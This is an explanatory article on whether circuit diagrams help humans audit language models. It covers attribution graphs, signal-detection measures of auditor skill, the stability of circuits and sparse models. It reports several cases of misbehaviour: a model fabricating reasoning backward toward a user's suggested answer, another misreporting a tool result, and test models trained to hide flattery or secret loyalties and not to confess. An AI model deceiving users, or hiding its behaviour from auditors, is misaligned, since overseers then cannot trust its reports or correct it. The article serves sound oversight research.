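# Do circuit diagrams help human auditors catch model misbehaviour?

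## What an auditor hopes to learn from a circuit diagram, and how to measure success

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside neural networks as well as their outputs. Much of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers design the training process that determines what a model learns, but the result is a mass of numbers that no one can read directly. Researchers therefore look for parts of the computation, called circuits, that they can describe in ordinary words. They usually present a circuit as a diagram of labelled boxes joined by arrows.

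Safety is one motive for the work. A model can give acceptable answers for unacceptable reasons, such as telling users what they want to hear or pursuing a goal its developers never intended. An auditor, someone who examines a model to find misbehaviour, might miss this in the answers but notice it in the diagram. Whether auditors do so is an open question. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that it is unclear whether current methods suffice for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial comparing human auditors who had circuit diagrams of a language model with auditors who did not. The available evidence comes from related experiments, which differ in the kind of diagram, the task and the measure of success.

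### A small circuit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person would, or it could have memorised a similar sentence from its training data. The answer is the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at the model's internal computation.

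They worked with units called features. A feature is a pattern inside the model that tends to be active when a recognisable concept is present, and they used an auxiliary tool to find these patterns. For this prompt they found features for Dallas, Texas and the idea of a capital. They also found features, which they labelled "say a capital" and "say Austin", that push the model towards particular words.

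A circuit is the set of components, and the influences between them, that accounts for a given behaviour in a model. An attribution graph is a circuit diagram for a single prompt. Its nodes are features, and its links estimate how much one feature contributed to another. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from the Dallas features through Texas to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model reaches the answer in two steps and also, to some extent, directly.

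The method traces a simplified stand-in for the model, so the graph is a hypothesis about the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

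Labels such as "Texas" are interpretations. A researcher typically assigns one after reading passages on which the feature is active, so an auditor who studies a finished diagram relies partly on somebody else's judgement about what each box means. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that all earlier circuit tracing depended on such ad hoc human interpretation, and introduces a system to automate it. Anyone can now use a public tool to inspect these graphs for certain openly available models, though Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal the model's internal steps.

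### Circuit diagrams, reasoning graphs and workflow diagrams

People also use two other kinds of box-and-arrow diagram to oversee AI systems, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one kind for evidence about another.

A reasoning graph is a drawing of the reasoning steps that a model states in words. Many models write out these steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The interface in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) turns the written steps into an interactive graph. ReasonDiag, the system in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), displays the steps both as a node-link diagram and as a row joined by arcs.

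That text need not match the internal computation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, by 5. The prompt included an answer, 4, that the user had supposedly found by hand. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. A reasoning graph of this passage would contain a forward chain from the cosine to the product. The attribution graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5 to find a value that would produce the suggested answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new one. Changing the suggestion did not alter the result on a problem that the model could solve, the square root of 0.64.

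A workflow diagram shows the software around the models. Many applications pass a task among several AI agents and tools, and *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the graphs developers build to do this. The nodes are agents, tools, loops, routers that choose the next branch, and checkpoints that require a person's approval. The links pass data and control between nodes. Because the developer fixes this structure in advance, an analyst can extract it from the source code. Other workflow graphs are built from a record of what an agent did. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) studies these graphs as a way for users to review completed tasks.

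| Drawing | A box stands for | An arrow stands for | Source of the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram | A feature or a group of features | An estimated influence inside the model | Analysis of the model's internal activity |
| Reasoning graph | A step that the model wrote down | A dependence between written steps | The model's text |
| Workflow diagram | An agent, tool or checkpoint | A transfer of data or control | The developer's code, or a record of a run |

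Each type of diagram can reveal different faults. A workflow diagram can make it obvious that a payment goes out before anyone approves it, but it doesn't show why an agent proposed the payment. A reasoning graph can help a reader find an arithmetic mistake, but only a circuit diagram could reveal the backward step from 4 to 0.8.

Each box in a reasoning graph holds a sentence, which the reader can often check against general knowledge or with a calculator. To check a box labelled "say a capital" in a circuit diagram, the reader has to study the feature or run an intervention. Experiments with reasoning graphs are therefore good evidence about whether a graph layout helps people follow a chain of steps, but weaker evidence about whether people can audit a model's internals.

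### Three auditing tasks

The auditor's least demanding task is to decide whether a single answer, perhaps given with an explanation, is right. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, participants judged whether a model's reasoning was correct and tried to find the step containing the error (localisation). Experimenters like this task because each judgement is quick and they can plant the faults themselves, so they know the right answers.

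A harder task is to use the diagram to confirm or reject a suspected flaw in a model when told what to look for. The cosine experiment was of this type. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had "a clear guess" about the result and that their experiment did not simulate audits where the auditor has no such guess.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which auditors noticed the model misreporting a tool's output. In one test, the tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model stated that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so the auditors asked whether the model intended to deceive. An attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation, that the model had already computed 491 while reading the question and drew on that result when it wrote its reply. The graph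 did not remove every concern, because deception-related features did become active just after the reply. Still, the case shows that a diagram may be useful for providing evidence against suspected misbehaviour. Because no one had planted the fault, the auditors' conclusion cannot be checked against a known answer.

The hardest task is to find an unsuspected flaw. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for this purpose in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent that knew a hidden behaviour existed but not which one. It questioned the model, used whatever tools it had, and ended with ten guesses. The audit succeeded if any guess was correct. This is still easier than a real search, where the auditor cannot assume there is anything to find.

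A circuit diagram could help an auditor a great deal in checking a specific suspicion but very little in an open search, because an attribution graph covers only one prompt. An auditor with a suspicion can choose a prompt that should trigger the behaviour and look for a particular path in its graph. Without a suspicion, the auditor has to choose among countless prompts, and the graphs of ordinary prompts may show no trace of a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

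### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Suppose an auditor reviews a batch of outputs and flags those that seem faulty. Three quantities describe the situation:

- The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the auditor flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the auditor flags.
- The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty.

The hit rate alone is a poor measure of skill, since an auditor who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. The skill that matters is discrimination, the ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones. Psychologists measure it with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

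The theory treats each case as producing some degree of suspicion in the auditor. Sound cases produce a spread of values in the shape of a bell curve. Faulty cases produce a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher up if the auditor has any skill. The auditor sets a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. In this basic version of the theory, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains, discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, pronounced "d prime":

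d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area is to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% is to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, d′ is 0 and the auditor does no better than flagging at random.

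In an example with invented figures, an auditor reviews 1,000 outputs without a circuit diagram, then an equivalent batch with one. Each batch has 20 faulty outputs, a base rate of 2%.

| | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged, of 20 | 16 (80%) | 18 (90%) |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 980 | 98 (10%) | 196 (20%) |
| z(hit rate) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.28 | −0.84 |
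| d′ | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 14% | 8% |

A study that counted only the faults caught would report an improvement from 80% to 90%, even though d′ has not changed. The diagram has made the auditor more suspicious but no better at telling faulty from sound, and an instruction to be stricter could have had the same effect. If the diagram had improved discrimination, giving 90% hits with the original 10% false alarms, d′ would have risen to about 2.56.

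Extra suspicion can still be worthwhile. Here it catches two more faults but raises 98 more false alarms, or 49 for each fault, so it is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 49 times as bad as investigating needlessly. That may well be true for sabotage, but it is unlikely for a wrong date in a summary. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the general rule that the best threshold depends on the base rate and on how good or bad each possible result is.

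Overall accuracy is also an unreliable measure when faults are rare. In the example, the auditor's accuracy falls from 89.8% to 80.2%, while someone who flagged nothing would be right 98% of the time.

Benk and Miller (2026) observed a shift of this kind in people in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 participants to look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a particular theme was present. Some had no help, and the others had one of four forms of AI assistance, set to be right 70% of the time. All three forms that included a recommendation lowered the amount of evidence participants needed before they declared a theme present, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, though this doesn't prove they were equal. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the shift, although the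 word task is very different from a model audit.

The same separation applies to trust. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes between a person's skill at sorting AI advice into right and wrong and their general readiness to accept it. Trust calibration is how closely acceptance follows correctness. An explanation that makes people accept less advice, whether right or wrong, has not improved their calibration, even if they accept fewer errors.

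If an auditor catches all 20 faults, the hit rate is 1 and z is infinite, so d′ has no usable value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a common remedy, which is to add one half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty cases. 20 out of 20 then becomes 20.5 out of 21, and z becomes about 1.98. The same correction applies to the false-alarm rate. Even with this correction, 20 faulty outputs is a small sample, and the difference between 16 and 18 catches could easily be luck.

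False alarm rates are also difficult to measure in an open search, because an auditor can name any number of possible flaws and there is no fixed list of sound cases to count. One solution is to mix sound models in with the faulty ones and let the auditor report that nothing is wrong. AuditBench's success score measures only hits, because it credits correct guesses about models known to be faulty.

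### What to compare the diagram with

The obvious comparison is between auditors who have the diagram and auditors who have no explanation. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) found that most studies of explanations used this baseline. It shows whether auditors do better with the diagram than with what they already have, but not why. They may have benefited from the diagram's information or its layout, or they may simply have spent longer on each case. In Benk and Miller's experiment, average decision times ranged from 28.9 to 48.5 seconds depending on the form of help, so an experimenter has to record time.

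To measure what the drawing itself contributes, an experimenter needs a group that reads the same content as text. For the Dallas graph, that text could list sentences such as "the Dallas features strengthen the Texas features", with the strength of each link. If readers of the list do as well as readers of the graph, the benefit comes from the information, not the picture. This comparison is easy in studies of reasoning graphs, because the content of those graphs starts as text. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* also included other interactive formats, which helps separate the benefit of a graph from the benefit of clicking through the steps. Producing a text version of a circuit diagram takes more work, though ADAG already generates written descriptions of groups of features.

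A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the case. It controls for the effect of merely being given an explanation. The 2018 survey traces the idea to a psychology experiment in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one.

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared three ways of teaching chess tactics. During practice, one group saw recommended moves with no explanation, a second read placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third read informative explanations that named the tactic. On later puzzles without help, the informative group scored significantly higher than the placebo group, 0.129 against 0.102 on a scale that combined speed and errors. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which did not differ significantly from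 the informative group's score. Satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three groups. Neither a satisfaction questionnaire nor a comparison with the no-explanation group would therefore have shown the value of the informative explanations. The experimenters suspect that the pop-up messages annoyed people, and a placebo controls for this because both groups see messages. The study was small, with 70 people in the final analysis of the test puzzles.

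Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, found a related effect using language models instead of human readers. Written explanations of an energy forecast raised the models' stated confidence but not their accuracy. A placebo control showed that the added confidence came from the presence of text, regardless of its content.

A convincing placebo for a circuit diagram needs a similar number of boxes and similar labels and arrows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which interpretability methods, including circuit discovery, produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and so had learned nothing. An experimenter could therefore make a placebo by running the usual method on a randomised copy of the model, or could show the auditor a genuine diagram from a different prompt. If auditors find as many faults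 with the placebos as with the correct diagrams, and raise as many false alarms, they are not using the information in the circuit.

A trial's result also depends on which cases it includes. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A trial that used only such prompts would measure how well diagrams work at their best, but an auditor who has to examine whatever a model produces would also face prompts like the other three quarters.

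## How an attribution graph is made, and what it leaves out

Researchers simplify the model at every step of making an attribution graph, and each simplification can remove something an auditor needs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Dallas graph. The researchers tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small research model with 18 layers. They train a second network whose parts are easier to interpret, substitute it for some of the original model, and calculate how the new parts affect one another on one prompt. They then discard the weaker links, group and label what remains, and test the result on the original model.

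### Replacing neurons with features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token with many simple units called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so neurons don't work well as the boxes in a diagram.

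To get better boxes, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs using features. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ a_1 + D_2→ℓ a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the activity of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are tables of numbers that the transcoder learns. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. Training reduces the squared difference between the estimate and the true output, and penalises activity so that only a few features are active at once.

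The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so the features missed a substantial part of what the MLPs do. One reason is that even 30 million features do not cover every concept the model may have learned. Larger transcoders do better but take more computation to train. For Google's openly available Gemma 2 models, the researchers estimated that training would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor for a transcoder with 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter model, and about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter model.

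The cross-layer design makes graphs shorter, which helps the reader but can hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a simpler transcoder that treats each layer separately produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at the first layer. The simpler transcoder's graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that alternately reinforced each other. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph hides it.

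### Error nodes and fixed attention

The researchers swap out the model's MLPs and call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of test prompts. That is too low for studying a particular answer, so they correct the replacement separately for each prompt.

The correction adds an error node at each layer and token, which holds the difference between the transcoder's estimate and the true MLP output. It also copies the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier tokens, and holds them fixed, along with certain scaling factors. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the correction guarantees this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

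An error node has no label and no incoming links, so a reader cannot trace a path back past one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace what had set off the refusal. They think there were so many error nodes because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. This is a serious weakness for auditing, since people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts.

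Fixing attention leaves another gap, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on text following "(b)", but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that were active on correct answers. They report that this gap made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), which presents a public tool for making such graphs, mentions later work that tries to close the gap by finding features in attention as well.

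### Calculating the links

Once attention is fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. The weight of the link from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activity of the source on this prompt and w_s→t is the effect of each unit of that activity on the target. To find w, the method adds up every route by which the source's output can reach the target's input, either by staying at the same token or by moving through the fixed attention patterns.

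The links into a feature add up to its input. In an example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature has an activity of 4 and an effect of 0.5 on a Texas feature, so its link has a weight of 2. Another feature has an activity of 3 and an effect of −0.2, so its link has a weight of −0.6. An error node contributes 0.4. The Texas feature's input is then 2 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.8, and the feature is active if 1.8 is above its threshold.

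Hanna and colleagues point out that these weights are exact, whereas some earlier methods could only approximate the links between features. The weights are exact for the corrected replacement on one prompt. In the original model, changing a feature could also change the attention patterns, and the weights don't include that effect.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher needs to know what switched these features off, but the graph doesn't show them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". An auditor asking why a model failed to refuse a harmful request would have a similar problem, and would need some idea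 of which missing features to look for.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The researchers therefore keep only the nodes and links with the most influence on the token that the model is about to produce. They first ignore the sign of each link, so that suppression counts as much as support, and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the table of rescaled links, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

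B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A covers direct links, A² covers paths with two links, and so on. Suppose that "say Austin" supplies half the input to the output "Austin", and that Texas supplies 60% of the input to "say Austin". This path gives Texas an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If Texas also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.4.

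The pruning rule then has two stages:

1. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total.
2. Recalculate influence in the smaller graph. Score each link by its rescaled weight multiplied by the influence of the node it enters, and keep the highest-scoring links until they account for 98% of the total.

With these settings, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of links by a factor of about 500. A pruned graph still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, and say that they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph manageable. They show the effect of different choices on a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

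| Node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes. The default graph has less than a quarter as many nodes as the largest one, but it leaves 30% of that input unexplained.

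Pruning is a sensible way to find the main reasons for an output, but it is less suitable for an auditor looking for a faint sign of something unexpected. It removes features with little influence on the token being explained, even if their labels would have alarmed the auditor. It can also remove many contributions that are each small but matter together.

### Grouping and labelling

Researchers next combine related features into groups called supernodes, which are the boxes in the simplified Dallas diagram. In another example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers put them in one box. They do this by hand, since none of the automatic methods they tried could handle every case. They also leave out nodes they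 consider necessary but uninteresting, such as those that represent a sum as being about mathematics. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams account for.

The labels are a further source of error. Ameisen and colleagues found their own labels more reliable than machine-written ones, but far from perfect. They could check their labels unusually well on addition, because they could run the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found many mistakes. For example, they had labelled one feature as being for any sum ending in 5, when it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect worse errors with subjects such as refusal, where there may be many slightly different features and no one can test every input.

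A label can also be too broad. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. An auditor who reads "say 'during'" on a box could easily assume it stands for the model's general way of producing the word.

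All this makes the graphs slow to read. Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues add that the raw graphs are not particularly useful without their interactive interface, which takes some time to master. They gained satisfying insight into about one prompt in four, but they are experts and chose the prompts themselves.

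### From one prompt to others

Each graph explains one token of one response, so a long answer would need many graphs. Ameisen and colleagues tried instead to use the transcoder's fixed weights to make a single map of the model's connections that holds for every prompt. Many of the strongest connections were between features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Filtering the connections by how often features are active together helped, but it probably misses cases where one feature consistently prevents another from becoming active. The researchers could easily interpret the map when they restricted it to addition, but they found the connections across all subjects hard to understand.

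An auditor therefore has to generalise from individual graphs, and can miss a behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers.

### Testing the graph on the original model

Interventions like those on the Dallas graph test faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this on 20 prompts by suppressing each feature in the graphs in turn. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects (1 would mean identical rankings). Predictions were less accurate across more layers. When the researchers disturbed the replacement model and the original in the same way, the resulting changes were reasonably similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

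In the diagram for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate paths. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was the one that adding 9 and 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91. These results support the diagram's two separate paths, but not a detailed account of how the model picks a digit.

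These tests are also less demanding than they look. With attention held fixed, a direct link from one feature to the next is almost certain to pass, because the link weight and the intervention depend on the same fixed numbers. The tests are useful mainly for showing whether the effect continues to later features and the output. The researchers usually tested whole supernodes, often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

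Passing such a test makes it more likely that a path in the graph is real, but the test cannot reveal paths the graph has missed. Lindsey and colleagues warn that there is "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss safety-relevant computation, and that failing to find a problem should therefore provide only modest reassurance.

### Would another analyst draw the same graph?

An auditor's conclusion should not depend on arbitrary settings. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) tested how much the choice of pruning thresholds changes an attribution graph. He used graphs for short factual prompts from two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and pruned each graph with nine combinations of thresholds. The overlap between two pruned graphs, measured as the number of links in both divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama. Two graphs of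 equal size with an overlap of 0.33 share half their links.

Parekh chose sharply different settings, some keeping few nodes but many links and others the reverse, so analysts who stayed close to the usual thresholds would probably agree more. He also found a stable core of links that survived all nine settings. There were only about one-fortieth as many of these as links that survived at least one setting, but they carried 81% of the total link weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. In a further test on 20 prompts, he copied the activity of the core's features from one prompt into another. This moved the output towards the first prompt's answer 57% as far as copying all the features that had survived at least one setting. An auditor could reasonably trust the core more, but the features outside it clearly matter too.

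Pruning is only one of the choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight that an analyst makes when searching for a circuit, including how to disable a component, how to measure the effect and how to word the prompts. In its experiments on GPT-2 small, an old model, the circuits varied enough for the paper to conclude that circuit evidence does not hold up under defensible changes of method. The circuits were still more stable than chance, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence that paraphrasing the prompts can change a circuit considerably, and proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit stays the same under limited changes to the examples.

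Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made the broadest comparison, with six tasks and five models. They asked whether a circuit is consistent (the same parts recur across examples of a task) and specific (it matters more to that task than to others). They looked for coarse circuits, made of attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) and whole MLPs, and fine ones, made of individual neurons. The first two rows of the table give results for one of their two search methods.

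| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half the examples (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Overlap between the two methods' circuits for the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The coarse circuits were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. Disabling the circuit for addition hurt addition about as much as disabling another task's circuit. The fine circuits were specific, but they changed from example to example. At the coarse level, the circuits also varied more with the method than with the task. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

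These circuits describe whole tasks, whereas attribution graphs describe single prompts. Li and Subramani also ran a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B with features, but these came from sparse autoencoders rather than a cross-layer transcoder. The feature circuits were about as specific as the neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. If the same is true of attribution graphs, a box that is central in one prompt's graph will often be missing from the graph for another prompt of the same kind.

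*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Its graphs trace how a model comes to represent a concept such as toxicity or sentiment, over 100 prompts per concept. The graphs differed in their peripheral features but shared a core, in which the most predictive features appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. The two findings are compatible because a feature that appears on 10% of prompts is rare, but still ten times as common as one that appears on 1%.

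Some disagreement between circuits comes from errors in measurement. The direct way to measure a component's importance is to replace its activity with its activity on a different prompt and see how the output changes. Doing this for every component takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the output. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the estimates with the measured effects for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five most important components, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread in true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 was the 7th most important by direct measurement but came 27th in the estimates. A correction that also accounts for curvature moved it up to 12th.

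Zhang and Wang experimented mainly on attention heads and neurons. They traced most of the error in a straight-line estimate to the way the rest of the network responds to a change, which the estimate cannot capture. An attribution graph avoids the estimate by freezing much of that response, but the original model still responds. This is probably one reason interventions on that model do not always match the graph.

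### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several circuits can fit the same behaviour equally well, which researchers call non-identifiability, so better measurement would not remove all disagreement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work that listed every valid explanation of some small networks trained on logical functions, and often found more than one for the same behaviour.

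A simple case is a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose that it has four internal units:

- P is 1 if at least one input is 1.
- Q is 1 if both inputs are 1.
- R is 1 if only the first input is 1.
- S is 1 if only the second input is 1.

The network calculates P − Q + R + S and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If an analyst keeps only P and Q, the total is 1 or 0 in these two cases, so the network still gives the right answer every time. The same is true if the analyst keeps only R and S. Each pair is a complete circuit for the behaviour, and the two circuits share no units. Disabling either pair leaves the output unchanged, so an analyst testing which units are necessary could conclude that neither pair matters.

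An attribution graph of this network would show all the active units, because it starts with everything and removes what has little influence. This is an advantage over methods that search for the smallest working circuit. But the graph depends on the transcoder, where the same problem arises. Ameisen and colleagues note that a transcoder could reproduce the model's internal activity perfectly on its training data and still have learned a different way of calculating it.

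Analysts can also disagree about what a circuit means. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that two tasks with different wording shared about 78% of their important attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as a sign that the model reuses an algorithm. Li and Subramani later found large overlaps even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions. This weakens the inference, because the shared parts may be ones the model needs for every task.

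### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be simpler from the start, instead of simplifying a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights (the numbers that connect its parts) to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the model had less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

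OpenAI researchers trained these sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for one task, closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 links. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type.

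Here the diagram shows the model's actual parts, with no transcoder or error nodes. The researchers also checked that the circuits were sufficient and necessary for the task. The model still performed well when they set everything outside a circuit to its average value, but its performance fell severely when they removed the circuit.

In one case, researchers found a fault in a model by understanding its circuit. The model had to decide whether a list of numbers needed one closing bracket or two. Its circuit estimated how deeply the list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on long lists. Long lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail.

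Small circuits still took time to understand. Gao and colleagues picked three to examine closely because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing unnecessary nodes and testing their descriptions.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they are less capable. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. By comparison, Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller of the two models in Parekh's study, has about a billion weights. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

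An auditor usually has to examine a model that already exists. For this purpose, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. Their results are preliminary, and the approach raises the problem of faithfulness again, because the auditor is reading the circuits of a substitute rather than the model being audited.

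## How large and dense a graph people can read

An accurate circuit diagram is of little use to an auditor who cannot read it. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied how people read node-link diagrams, which are graphs drawn as points or boxes joined by lines. Their experiments used abstract networks or programs drawn as diagrams, not AI models, so they can show when a drawing becomes too complex to follow but not whether its reader would recognise misbehaviour.

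### What reading a graph involves

Suppose an auditor wants to know how "Dallas" in a prompt led to the answer "Austin". The auditor has to find the boxes for both words, then follow lines from box to box until they reach the answer. If several lines leave a box, the auditor has to choose one and remember to come back for the others. Finding the shortest or strongest path also means remembering the best one so far and comparing each new path with it.

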